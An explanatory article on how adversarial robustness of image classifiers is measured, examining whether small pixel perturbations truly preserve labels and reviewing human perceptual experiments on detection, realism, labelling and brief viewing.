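# Human perceptual experiments as the ground truth for model robustness claims

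## The assumption that a small change leaves the true label alone

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "school bus". Researchers slightly alter pictures whose class they know and count how often the classifier still answers correctly. This count measures robustness only if the alterations don't change the correct class, which usually depends on what people see in the picture. The direct way to check is a human perceptual experiment, in which people label or compare altered pictures under controlled conditions.

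*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) calls a photograph of a panda the canonical example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed a faint pattern of noise from the internal workings of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and added it to the photograph. GoogLeNet then classified the picture as a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look identical to a person.

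Every claim about robustness relies on a conclusion like "the model changed its answer and should not have." Running the model on the original and altered pictures can establish that the answer changed, but not that it should have stayed the same, because that depends on what the altered picture shows.

### How researchers measure a small change

A perturbation is a change to an input, often one that an optimiser has chosen to make a model err. A computer represents a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. A norm measures the size of the whole list of changes as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three most widely used norms. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed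 pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightnesses (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), and a perturbed copy has (0.20, 0.53, 0.86). The changes are 0, +0.03 and −0.04. Two pixels changed, so the ℓ0 size is 2. The ℓ2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.04. A second copy, (0.25, 0.50, 0.90), changes one pixel by 0.05, so its sizes are 1, 0.05 and 0.05. The second copy is closer to the original than the first by ℓ0, farther by ℓ∞, and equally far by ℓ2.

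The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change a test allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard with fixed limits. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, the limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture change by up to eight levels at once.

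Carlini and Wagner treat such norms as reasonable approximations of how different two pictures look to people, but add that no distance metric measures this perfectly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most pictures, is a large change in any of these norms.

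### Robust accuracy and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which a model keeps the original correct label under every allowed change. For a model f, a test picture x with label y, and a perturbed picture x′:

robust accuracy = Pr over (x, y) of [ f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, measured in the chosen norm. A picture counts as a failure if even one perturbation succeeds.

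Nobody can try every x′, and computing the exact robust accuracy is generally intractable. Croce and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack, a sequence of four attack algorithms, each run on the pictures that the model still classified correctly after the previous attacks. An attack can miss a perturbation that would change the model's answer, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model in their published leaderboard classified 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.56% under the strongest attacks tried on it.

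A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness by proving mathematically that its output does not change anywhere within a stated perturbation limit of a given input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) discusses a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm. For 87% of the test digits, the model provably gives the original label unless an attacker changes any pixel's value by more than 0.4. The proof covers only the model's output, not what the altered digit looks like.

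### The labelling oracle and the hidden premise

Tramèr and colleagues assume a labelling oracle O, an idealised source of correct labels. For any picture x, O(x) is either one of the classes or a special output, ⊥, for pictures that nobody can label. Real studies replace the oracle with a group of human raters, and ⊥ then means they judged that a scrawl is not a digit.

With an oracle in hand, the broadest notion of a model's failure is f(x′) ≠ O(x′), a wrong answer on any input whatever. Checking for it takes a fresh human label for each new x′, and an attack algorithm may go through a great many. Tramèr and colleagues call this definition difficult to work with because it relies on the oracle, and they describe the shortcut that became customary. Start from a picture whose label is known, keep the change small, and treat any change of answer as an error. The shortcut is sound under one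 premise:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then O(x′) = O(x)

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, named this assumption "truth proximity". It means that every picture within the perturbation limit has the same true label as the original, including pictures that no person has ever looked at.

The assumption can fail in two ways. The oracle's label O(x′) may be another class, as when a few altered pixels turn a 3 into a 5, or it may be ⊥, when the change has ruined the picture. Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class. Keeping ε below ε\*(x) prevents the first failure but not the second, because their definition of ε\* doesn't cover ⊥. The safe limit also varies from picture to picture, while a benchmark sets one limit for all of them. Finding a better distance measure is not an easy fix, since Tramèr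 and colleagues prove that building one that always agrees with the oracle is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### Stability against the old label, correctness at the new point

Robust accuracy compares f(x′) with y, the label that the picture had before the change, so it measures stability, meaning whether the model's output stays where it was. The output is correct at the new point if f(x′) = O(x′). *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formula and states that "robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness". The possible outcomes for a picture that began as a 3 show where stability and correctness differ.

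| People's label for the altered picture | Model's answer | Result under robust accuracy | Correct for the altered picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | success | yes |
| 3 | 5 | failure | no |
| 5 | 3 | success | no |
| 5 | 5 | failure | yes |
| not a digit | 3 | success | no correct digit exists |
| not a digit | 5 | failure | no correct digit exists |

The two measures agree as long as people still read a 3. Once people read a 5, the scoring wrongly gives credit to a model that answers 3 and none to a model that answers 5. Still answering 3 at that point is a case of excessive invariance, a model's failure to change its answer when the correct answer has changed.

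*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows how far the two measures can differ. It calls the stability measure "constant in the ball" and the correctness measure "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the limit. In one example, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label depends on whether certain positions hold an even or an odd number of ones. A model that computes this rule perfectly is never wrong, but flipping any one of those positions changes both the correct label and the model's answer, so the model fails the stability test on every input. A model can also have no stability failures and still err within the ball.

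Researchers tolerate this assumption because stability is easy to measure. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) explains that the stability definition needs only the labels of the test points, while the correctness definition needs the true label at every point around them. Diochnos and colleagues state that the two definitions agree when the model is right on the original inputs and truth proximity holds. They think both conditions can hold for pictures that look alike to people, but warn that neither holds in general.

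The bit-string rule is an extreme case, since changing one pixel does not usually change what a photograph shows. Muthukumar and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary vision. They apply noise, motion blur or colour saturation to an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, and the picture still shows a rose hip. A different change of the same size gives it a different true label. Any ℓ∞ limit wide enough to include the harmless changes also includes this one, and a model that keeps the rose hip label across that whole range must get the changed picture wrong. A tighter limit excludes the harmless changes. However, 240/255 is sixty times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet, so the example shows that a limit can be too wide, but not that the customary limits are.

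### Asserting the premise and testing it on people

Many papers simply assert that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged because its size limit, ε, is small. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best argument for this assumption. An 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not treat two images differently when they differ by less than the camera or file can record. This argument is convincing for their panda example and requires no human observers, but it does not apply to a limit of 8/255, which is eight times the smallest difference the file records.

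It also does not cover the same paper's tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where ε was 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue in a footnote that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and that human observers read such images without difficulty. This claim about human perception is plausible, but they report no experiment to support it. They acknowledge that in adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed pictures, the human labeller is "replaced with a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

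Later benchmarks kept the practice. Croce and colleagues take their limits from earlier literature and say they were chosen "such that the true label should stay the same". Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with the same rules, in which the attacker receives a picture from the data, may change it up to a norm limit, and succeeds if the model's answer differs from the original picture's label.

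Other researchers have shown the altered inputs to people. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) is an early example. Its attack on a digit classifier turned selected pixels fully on. The researchers recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. The first question gave participants a way to answer ⊥. Participants named the right digit 95.3% of the time on unaltered digits, 90% of the time when fewer than 14.29% of the pixels were changed, and 71% of the time above that threshold. The average successful attack changed only about 4% of the pixels.

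Papernot and colleagues took this as confirmation that the altered digits stay recognisable, and most of them do. But people still misread about one digit in ten below the threshold, roughly twice the rate for clean digits, and the premise, read strictly, allows no exceptions.

Recent benchmarks include such checks for inputs other than still pictures. In *INFACT* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, three annotators judged 200 altered video-and-question pairs for each type of alteration without seeing the original answers. They first decided whether the question was still answerable, then chose an answer. For single alterations, they found 98.5% to 100% of the items answerable, and their majority answer matched the original on 99.5% to 100% of those. For deliberately misleading captions, they found 94.0% of the items answerable and their majority answer matched the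 original on 94.5% of those, or about 89% of all items with such captions.

The same check works for mathematical reasoning. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a stress test for models that score the individual steps of a solution, three graduate researchers examined 500 altered solutions. When the alteration padded a solution with extra steps, the final answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning stayed valid in 96.4%. The final analysis left out solutions flagged as invalid.

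Human evidence supports this assumption less well at the customary perturbation limit on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a small human evaluation on the AutoAttack pictures that fooled their best model. They estimate that human performance would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. If they are right, a model with 100% robust accuracy on this benchmark would disagree with people on about a tenth of the pictures.

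### Why an adversarial example is a mistake and not a disagreement with people

Gilmer and colleagues observe that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They define it broadly as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues use the same definition and emphasize the word "mistake". They tested whether perturbations computed against image classifiers also mislead people, and found that the perturbations do influence people who see a picture for a fraction of a second. If they had defined an adversarial example as an input on which the answer departs from human judgment, then by definition none could have fooled a person. For the same reason, they do not require the perturbation to be imperceptible.

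The difference between the true answer and people's answers is easiest to see in a task with an independent truth. Whether a number is prime does not depend on what people guess, and people in a hurry will guess badly. Object recognition has no such independent truth. A perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues find it philosophically difficult to say what its real class is. They therefore count an answer as wrong if it differs from the human label of the clean picture, and assume that the perturbation was too small to change the true class.

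This is less circular than it sounds because the test subject only glimpses the picture, while the judge has unlimited time to look at it. The perturbations were large enough to notice, at ε = 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the evidence that they did not change the true class is fairly informal. Elsayed and colleagues invite readers to look at the printed pictures, and they collected 13 answers by email about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers often mistook for a snake.

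Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reject the idea that humans are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. They argue that people make errors on hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions, but that none of these is an adversarial example in the machine-learning sense, and that no such example is known for human vision. They concede that, strictly speaking, the question is open. Elsayed and colleagues limit their claim to people under time pressure. They write that researchers would need a better source of truth than human visual labels to show that a picture had fooled someone with unlimited time.

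## Unnoticed, similar-looking and same-label: three things human experiments test

Three separate questions each need their own experiment: whether people notice a change to an image, whether they find the two versions alike, and whether they give both the same label. Researchers often defend the premise that a perturbation keeps the true label by saying that people cannot see it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), for example, argues that perturbed images look identical or nearly identical to human observers and "hence" should belong to the same class.

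A change is unnoticed if viewers cannot tell an altered picture from an unaltered one. An altered picture is similar-looking if viewers judge that it closely resembles the original or looks just as realistic. It is same-label if people give it the same label as the original.

| Property | Typical task | Score from guessing | What that score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | Pick the altered picture out of two | 50% | Viewers cannot find the change |
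| Similar-looking | Pick the more realistic of two pictures | 50% | Neither looks more realistic, even if they visibly differ |
| Label-preserving | Name the digit in a single picture | 10% | Viewers cannot tell which digit it is |

An attacker trying to alter a digit secretly therefore wants people to score near chance when looking for the change and near 100% when naming the digit.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers in a similar way. Some need an altered input that nobody can distinguish from the original, some need an input that does not look suspicious, and some only need to preserve the content. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would strictly need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example.

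*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered pictures on people, also sets separate conditions for the label and for visibility. The label people most often give a picture must stay the same after it is altered, and their average rating of how modified the altered pictures look must be close to their average rating for real pictures.

### Changes that have one property and lack another

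Everyone can see heavy motion blur, but in the example from Muthukumar and colleagues a blurred rose hip is still a rose hip. The change preserves the label but is neither unnoticed nor similar-looking. Gilmer and colleagues describe how people who illegally stream boxing matches also make visible changes that preserve the content, cropping the video or re-filming a television screen to get past automatic copyright filters. Viewers notice the changes but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight.

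A picture can also look realistic after an obvious change. Fazlija and colleagues point out that a background wall looks natural in many colours. Someone comparing a photograph with a copy with the wall recoloured would spot the difference at once, but might find both equally realistic and would name the same objects in each.

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) shows the opposite case, in which changing one pixel turns a picture of a 6 into a 5, a difference of less than 1% in the ℓ2 norm. Kumar did not test this on people, but it is easy to believe because a 6 has a closed lower loop and a 5 has an open one. Viewers would probably call the two pictures very similar and still label them differently. Similarity judgments, which researchers use to train perceptual metrics, therefore cannot replace labels.

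### Testing whether people notice

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at a set rate. That rate is a convention. In a forced choice between two options, guessing gives 50% correct, and *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, sets the threshold at 76%. The number comes from a model in which each observation varies at random. If d′ is the size of the difference divided by the spread of that variation, then

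share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting d′ = 1 gives 76%.

People can still get some information from a change below the threshold. *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* asked participants which of three intervals contained a faint touch, and then for a second choice. The second choices were better than chance, which should not happen if a stimulus below the threshold has no effect.

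The threshold also depends on the procedure. *Characterizing Human Perception of Speed Differences in Walking* compares measurements of how well people notice that the two belts of a treadmill run at different speeds. For healthy young people, the just-noticeable difference was 4.7% in a forced-choice test and 13% in an earlier study in which the difference increased step by step until people reported it.

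Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, used just-noticeable differences to check whether norms match human vision. For each of three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, they chose ten fixed patterns of pixel changes, such as a small rectangle in the centre or the pattern computed by an attack. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen the pattern until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

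If a distance measure d matched human vision, the just-noticeable pictures in all ten directions would be equally far from the original. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest of these distances by the smallest:

κ = max over v of d(x₀ + a_v·v, x₀) / min over v of d(x₀ + a_v·v, x₀)

Here x₀ is the original picture, v is a direction, and a_v is the strength at which people notice the change. A perfect measure would have κ = 1. The lowest κ found for any measure on any picture was 5.7, for the 3-norm (the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes). On the panda, one set of estimates gave 14 for the ℓ∞ norm and about 143 for the ℓ2 norm. Other kinds of measure, including structural similarity (a standard formula for image quality) and distances between a neural network's internal representations of the pictures, did worse, all with κ close to 300 or higher.

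A companion paper, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), rules out the ℓ0 norm with a simpler argument. People notice a given pattern once it is strong enough, but strengthening it does not alter how many values it changes. The ℓ0 norm therefore cannot distinguish a version people notice from a weaker one they miss.

The customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 was too low for the cat picture and too high for the panda picture. On the cat, people noticed a change to the central rectangle only when its strength reached 35 on the 255-point scale, although an image classifier already labelled the picture a lynx at 20. On the panda, they noticed the pattern from the 2014 attack by Goodfellow and colleagues at a strength of 4.

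Sen and colleagues draw a conclusion about detection, which is what they tested. They list as limitations that they used few photographs and that participants could always go back to the original, which people outside the laboratory often cannot do. Their procedure resembles the step-by-step treadmill test, so a forced choice might have given lower thresholds. Lower thresholds would change the figures of 35 and 4 more than the ratios between directions. They did not ask anyone to name the animal, so the experiment doesn't show where the label changes.

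Few researchers had checked any of these three things. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those papers because earlier ones had. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports two image-distance measures for its perturbations. It does not call the perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance is not evidence of what people see.

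Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people detect perturbations at the limits robustness tests commonly use. They showed 330 people 50 pictures each and asked whether each picture was perturbed. Each of ten birds appeared unaltered and at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They detected a majority of the perturbed pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

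Four out of five pictures were perturbed, so a participant could have caught every one by always answering "perturbed". Participants missed some at low limits, so they did not do this. However, seeing the same bird in several versions may have made the stronger changes easier to spot.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack. That is reasonable if the attacker has to avoid human attention. But it is not evidence against using 8/255 as a limit in a robustness test, which requires only that people can still recognise the bird's species. Redgrave and Czajka did not test whether they could.

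Other studies found much lower detection rates at the same limit. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures, and flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The attack, the pictures and the share of altered pictures all differ from the bird survey, and any of them could explain the gap, so the perturbation limit alone does not determine the detection rate.

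A task's design can determine part of its result, as a second test in the same paper shows. Participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to select half of the pictures, the four rates must average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how visible any of them is.

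The meaning of a low score also depends on which answers participants can give. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack confined to a small patch of the picture. Its 28 participants compared altered and clean pictures side by side and could answer that both looked clean. They picked out the altered picture only 4.2% of the time, but guessing would have given 50% if they had been forced to choose one. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) asked volunteers to identify the perturbed photograph in pairs of faces. They performed at chance when the perturbation limit was 4/255 and were 60.8% correct when it was 8/255. There were only thirty pairs at each limit, so a small effect at 4/255 could have gone undetected.

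A good detection study also measures how often people report a change that is not there. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, included pairs of identical pictures for this purpose. Their 35 participants saw 240 pairs for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". They usually noticed a standard attack but mostly missed one that confined its changes to visually complex regions. Even so, the paper's statistical test shows that people answered "identical" less often for the second attack's pairs than for pairs that really were identical. Göpfert and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people did not perceive the second attack's pictures as different from the originals.

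### Testing whether pictures look equally real

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Its human study is a clear example of a realism task. The researchers altered 600 photographs and showed each one next to its original for two seconds. Raters then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic picture. In 2,740 answers from 93 raters, they chose the altered picture 47.01% ± 1.96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it looked as realistic as the original.

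Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that their pictures are "almost indistinguishable from natural images", which is a claim about detection, but they tested realism. A rater might see that a bicycle wheel curves differently in the two photographs and still not know which one is real. Even as a test of realism, the result is not quite perfect. The margin of 1.96 points is about what a 95% confidence interval would give for this many independent answers, and if it is one, 50% lies just outside it. For the labels, Xiao and colleagues rely on the reader's impression of the printed examples.

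Fazlija and colleagues tested realism more strictly. They explain that a study can fail to find a significant difference because it is too small, so a null result does not show that two sets of pictures look equally real. They set a tolerance of 0.2 points on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". An attack passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction.

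Six attacks that use recolouring or image-generating models and have no norm limit all failed this test, although earlier papers had claimed that such attacks are imperceptible. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones. The best attack's pictures had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real photographs in the same experiment. For the worst attack, the averages were −1.69 and 1.03.

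The average realism score for real photographs was about 0.9 or higher in four of the experiments, but 0.59 and 0.72 in the two with the most convincing attacks, where participants also took longer. People who keep seeing good fakes become less sure of real pictures, so a realism score means little without the score for real pictures from the same experiment.

Fazlija and colleagues call the property they measured imperceptibility, but they showed each picture on its own, so they tested whether it looked unmodified. A change could pass that test and still be obvious next to the original picture. Their attacks also had to defeat a model trained to resist perturbations, which may have made the changes more visible than in the papers that introduced the attacks.

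### Testing the label

The 349-person digit study in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* tested whether people still gave altered digits the same label. Its attack dates from 2015 and is also outdated now. The researchers first established a baseline with 74 participants and 222 unaltered digits. They then varied the number of changed pixels, with 184 participants and 1,707 samples, and found the drop in accuracy described above. Finally, they varied the strength of each pixel change, with 203 participants and 5,355 samples. These participants named 95% of the digits correctly overall, but only about 90% when the attack turned the changed pixels fully white or black.

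Because people still classify most of the digits correctly, the paper concludes that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation". This doesn't follow, since a person can read a 7 covered in bright specks and see every speck. The paper also remarks that darkened pixels seem harder for people to detect than brightened ones, which suggests that the brightened ones were visible. No participant had to look for a change. The study is better evidence for the premise behind robust accuracy, that the perturbation leaves the label unchanged, than for its own claim. Later labelling studies test this premise on photographs altered by newer attacks.

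### A chain of unnoticed steps from a cat to a dog

Even if an experiment proved that people do not notice changes of a certain size, it would not follow that such changes always preserve the label. The reason is the sorites paradox, an old puzzle about vague words in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists, as the first condition for the paradox, a finite series of values ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies.

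Two photographs are enough to build such a series. Let x₀ be a picture of a cat and x₂₅₅ a picture of a dog of the same size, and blend them in 255 equal steps:

xᵢ = x₀ + (i/255)·(x₂₅₅ − x₀)

No step changes any pixel by more than 1/255. Now take three premises:

1. People label x₀ a cat and x₂₅₅ a dog.
2. People do not notice the change from any picture in the series to the next.
3. A change that people do not notice never alters the label.

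By premises 2 and 3, x₁ has the same label as x₀, x₂ has the same label as x₁, and so on up to x₂₅₅, which must then be a cat. This contradicts premise 1, so at least one premise is false.

Premise 1 is safe to accept if the photographs are clear. Premise 2 has some experimental support, because participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey almost always missed perturbations of 1/255. Robustness researchers call a change unnoticed when people rarely detect it, and in that sense premise 2 can hold for the whole series, even if people do better than chance below the threshold and every step might be detectable over enough trials. Some philosophers deny on similar grounds that such a series can exist. A stricter sense of "unnoticed", in which no experiment of any length could reveal the change, might make premise 3 true, but no finite study could show that a change is unnoticed in that sense.

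Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim about every picture, because somewhere in the series an unnoticed step changes the label. This is true even if people refuse to label the middle pictures, which are ghostly overlays, since the label then changes from "cat" to ⊥ and later from ⊥ to "dog".

An experiment can easily miss the step. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, describe how people judge a series of ages in pairs. People call the age of 65 "old" when they compare it with 65 years and a day, but "middle-aged" when they compare it with a day less than 65. The category changes between one pair and the next, never within a pair. If people judge the blended pictures the same way, a study that asks them to label neighbouring pictures in pairs could find that both pictures in a pair always get the same label, which would seem to confirm premise 3.

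Having people label the pictures one at a time avoids this problem. The share who answer "cat" would then probably fall gradually. If it fell from 100% to 0%, it would drop by an average of only 0.4 percentage points per step, but at some step "cat" would stop being the most common answer.

The chain refutes only part of what robustness tests assume. Tests start from particular pictures, most of which show their subject clearly. Eight steps along the series from x₀, the picture is about 97% cat and 3% dog, and nobody would call it a dog, but eight steps from a picture near the middle may well change the label. A robustness test is sound if each of its pictures is farther from the nearest category boundary than the perturbation limit, in every direction an attacker can choose.

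This is plausible for clear photographs and small limits, but testing one direction cannot establish it for the others. Slowly blending a 6 into a 5 takes many small steps, while Kumar's route requires changing only one pixel. Models trained to resist perturbations don't reliably show where the boundaries lie either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagree. People largely agreed with one another about what these pictures showed, but individual models' agreement with the human labels was mostly at chance.

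## Brief and unlimited viewing: which human answer counts

The label a person gives a picture can depend on how long they look at it. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people pictures of objects turned at odd angles and offered two names for each. People chose the right name 69.8% of the time after seeing the picture for 40 milliseconds, and 98.9% of the time with unlimited viewing. Anyone who uses human labels as the standard for a model therefore has to decide how long the labellers may look.

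### Why experimenters limit the view

With unlimited time, people make almost no mistakes on clear photographs, which makes a small influence hard to detect. Suppose a viewer's impression of a picture is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer answers correctly whenever the impression is above zero. If the average impression is 3, the viewer is right Φ(3) = 99.87% of the time, and a perturbation that lowers the average by 0.2 reduces this to 99.74%. If a short exposure has already lowered the average to 1, the same perturbation reduces accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8%, a drop more than forty times as large. Short exposures make an influence measurable, but the resulting error rates can greatly exaggerate its effect on ordinary viewing.

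Brief viewing may also make human vision work more like an image classifier by limiting feedback in the brain. Signals from the eye pass forward through a series of visual areas, and later areas send feedback to earlier ones. Most of the classifiers in these experiments only pass signals forward. The brain keeps processing a picture after it is removed, because a trace persists. Experimenters therefore use backward masking, in which a strong, meaningless pattern replaces the picture and overwrites the trace.

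Many neuroscientists think that a mask disrupts feedback and spares the first forward pass. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews recordings from monkeys and other primates in which masks suppressed activity in the primary visual cortex from about 100 ms onward but generally left the earlier response intact. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, found a similar pattern in people. They showed pictures of 24 objects for 17 ms each, with a mask either 17 ms or 600 ms later, and trained a program to identify the object from electrical activity on the scalp. The early mask made the program less accurate only from about 110 ms after the picture appeared.

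The interpretation is still open to some doubt. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* describes a dispute over object substitution masking, a related technique whose effects some researchers can explain with forward processing alone. *Vision* (2025) estimates that a mask must replace a picture within about 30 to 40 ms to block the feedback check that it describes. By that estimate, an exposure of 60 ms or more would reduce feedback without removing it.

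Masks reduce accuracy most when the picture is hard to recognise. In *Beyond core object recognition*, a mask significantly reduced accuracy only when the object was partly hidden. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, cite several earlier studies in which masks impaired recognition under difficult but not easy viewing conditions.

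Limiting how long people see a picture is different from limiting how long they have to answer. In *SATBench* (2022), the picture stayed on the screen, and participants had to respond at a timed beep. Even specialists can confuse the two limits. A published review of the 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues says participants had up to 2.2 to 2.5 seconds to look and answer. They had about that long to press a button, but the picture disappeared after 63 ms.

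### The experiment on hurried viewers

Elsayed and colleagues first needed perturbations that might work on people. An attacker can calculate a perturbation from a classifier's internal workings, but nobody can do this with a brain. Because a perturbation that fools many models at once often fools models it was not designed for, the researchers computed each one against an ensemble of ten classifiers. In front of each classifier they placed a "retinal layer", which blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two models outside the ensemble.

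The 38 subjects sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A cross marked where to look, then a picture appeared for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions. Ten random high-contrast masks followed, each lasting 20 ms, and the subject pressed one of two buttons to name the class. The researchers had removed pictures whose overall colour or brightness revealed the class, including those of pets on large lawns, which were almost always dogs.

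They compared four kinds of picture:

| Picture | Purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | Measures the errors that brief viewing causes by itself | Any effect of a perturbation |
| Photograph perturbed towards the other class, ε = 32 | Tests whether errors increase | Whether any noise of this strength would do the same |
| Photograph with its perturbation flipped upside down, ε = 32 | Rules out the strength and general texture of the noise as the cause | Whether the unflipped pattern happens to cover useful details |
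| Photograph of a third class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two offered classes, ε = 40 | Rules out a mere loss of information, which would leave the choice at 50% | Whether anyone would say "dog" if "aeroplane" were an option |

The last condition is necessary because subjects choose between only two buttons. A subject who fails to recognise a cat perturbed towards "dog" can only err by answering "dog", so the error does not show that the subject saw anything dog-like. When the picture shows an aeroplane, both answers are wrong, and a preference for "dog" has to come from the perturbation.

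Subjects chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. They also made more errors on photographs with upright perturbations than on those with flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), the pair with the strongest bias when neither answer was right. Individuals varied considerably, with 22 of 35 subjects less accurate with upright perturbations than flipped ones for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

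Together, the two results are good evidence that the perturbations biased hurried viewers' answers in a particular direction, though the effect was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval).

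### The same perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, also repeated the cat-and-dog test with unlimited viewing. Fifty online participants gave the wrong answer on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the pictures with flipped perturbations. Veerabadran's team therefore accepts that part of the original effect may come from perturbations obscuring details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

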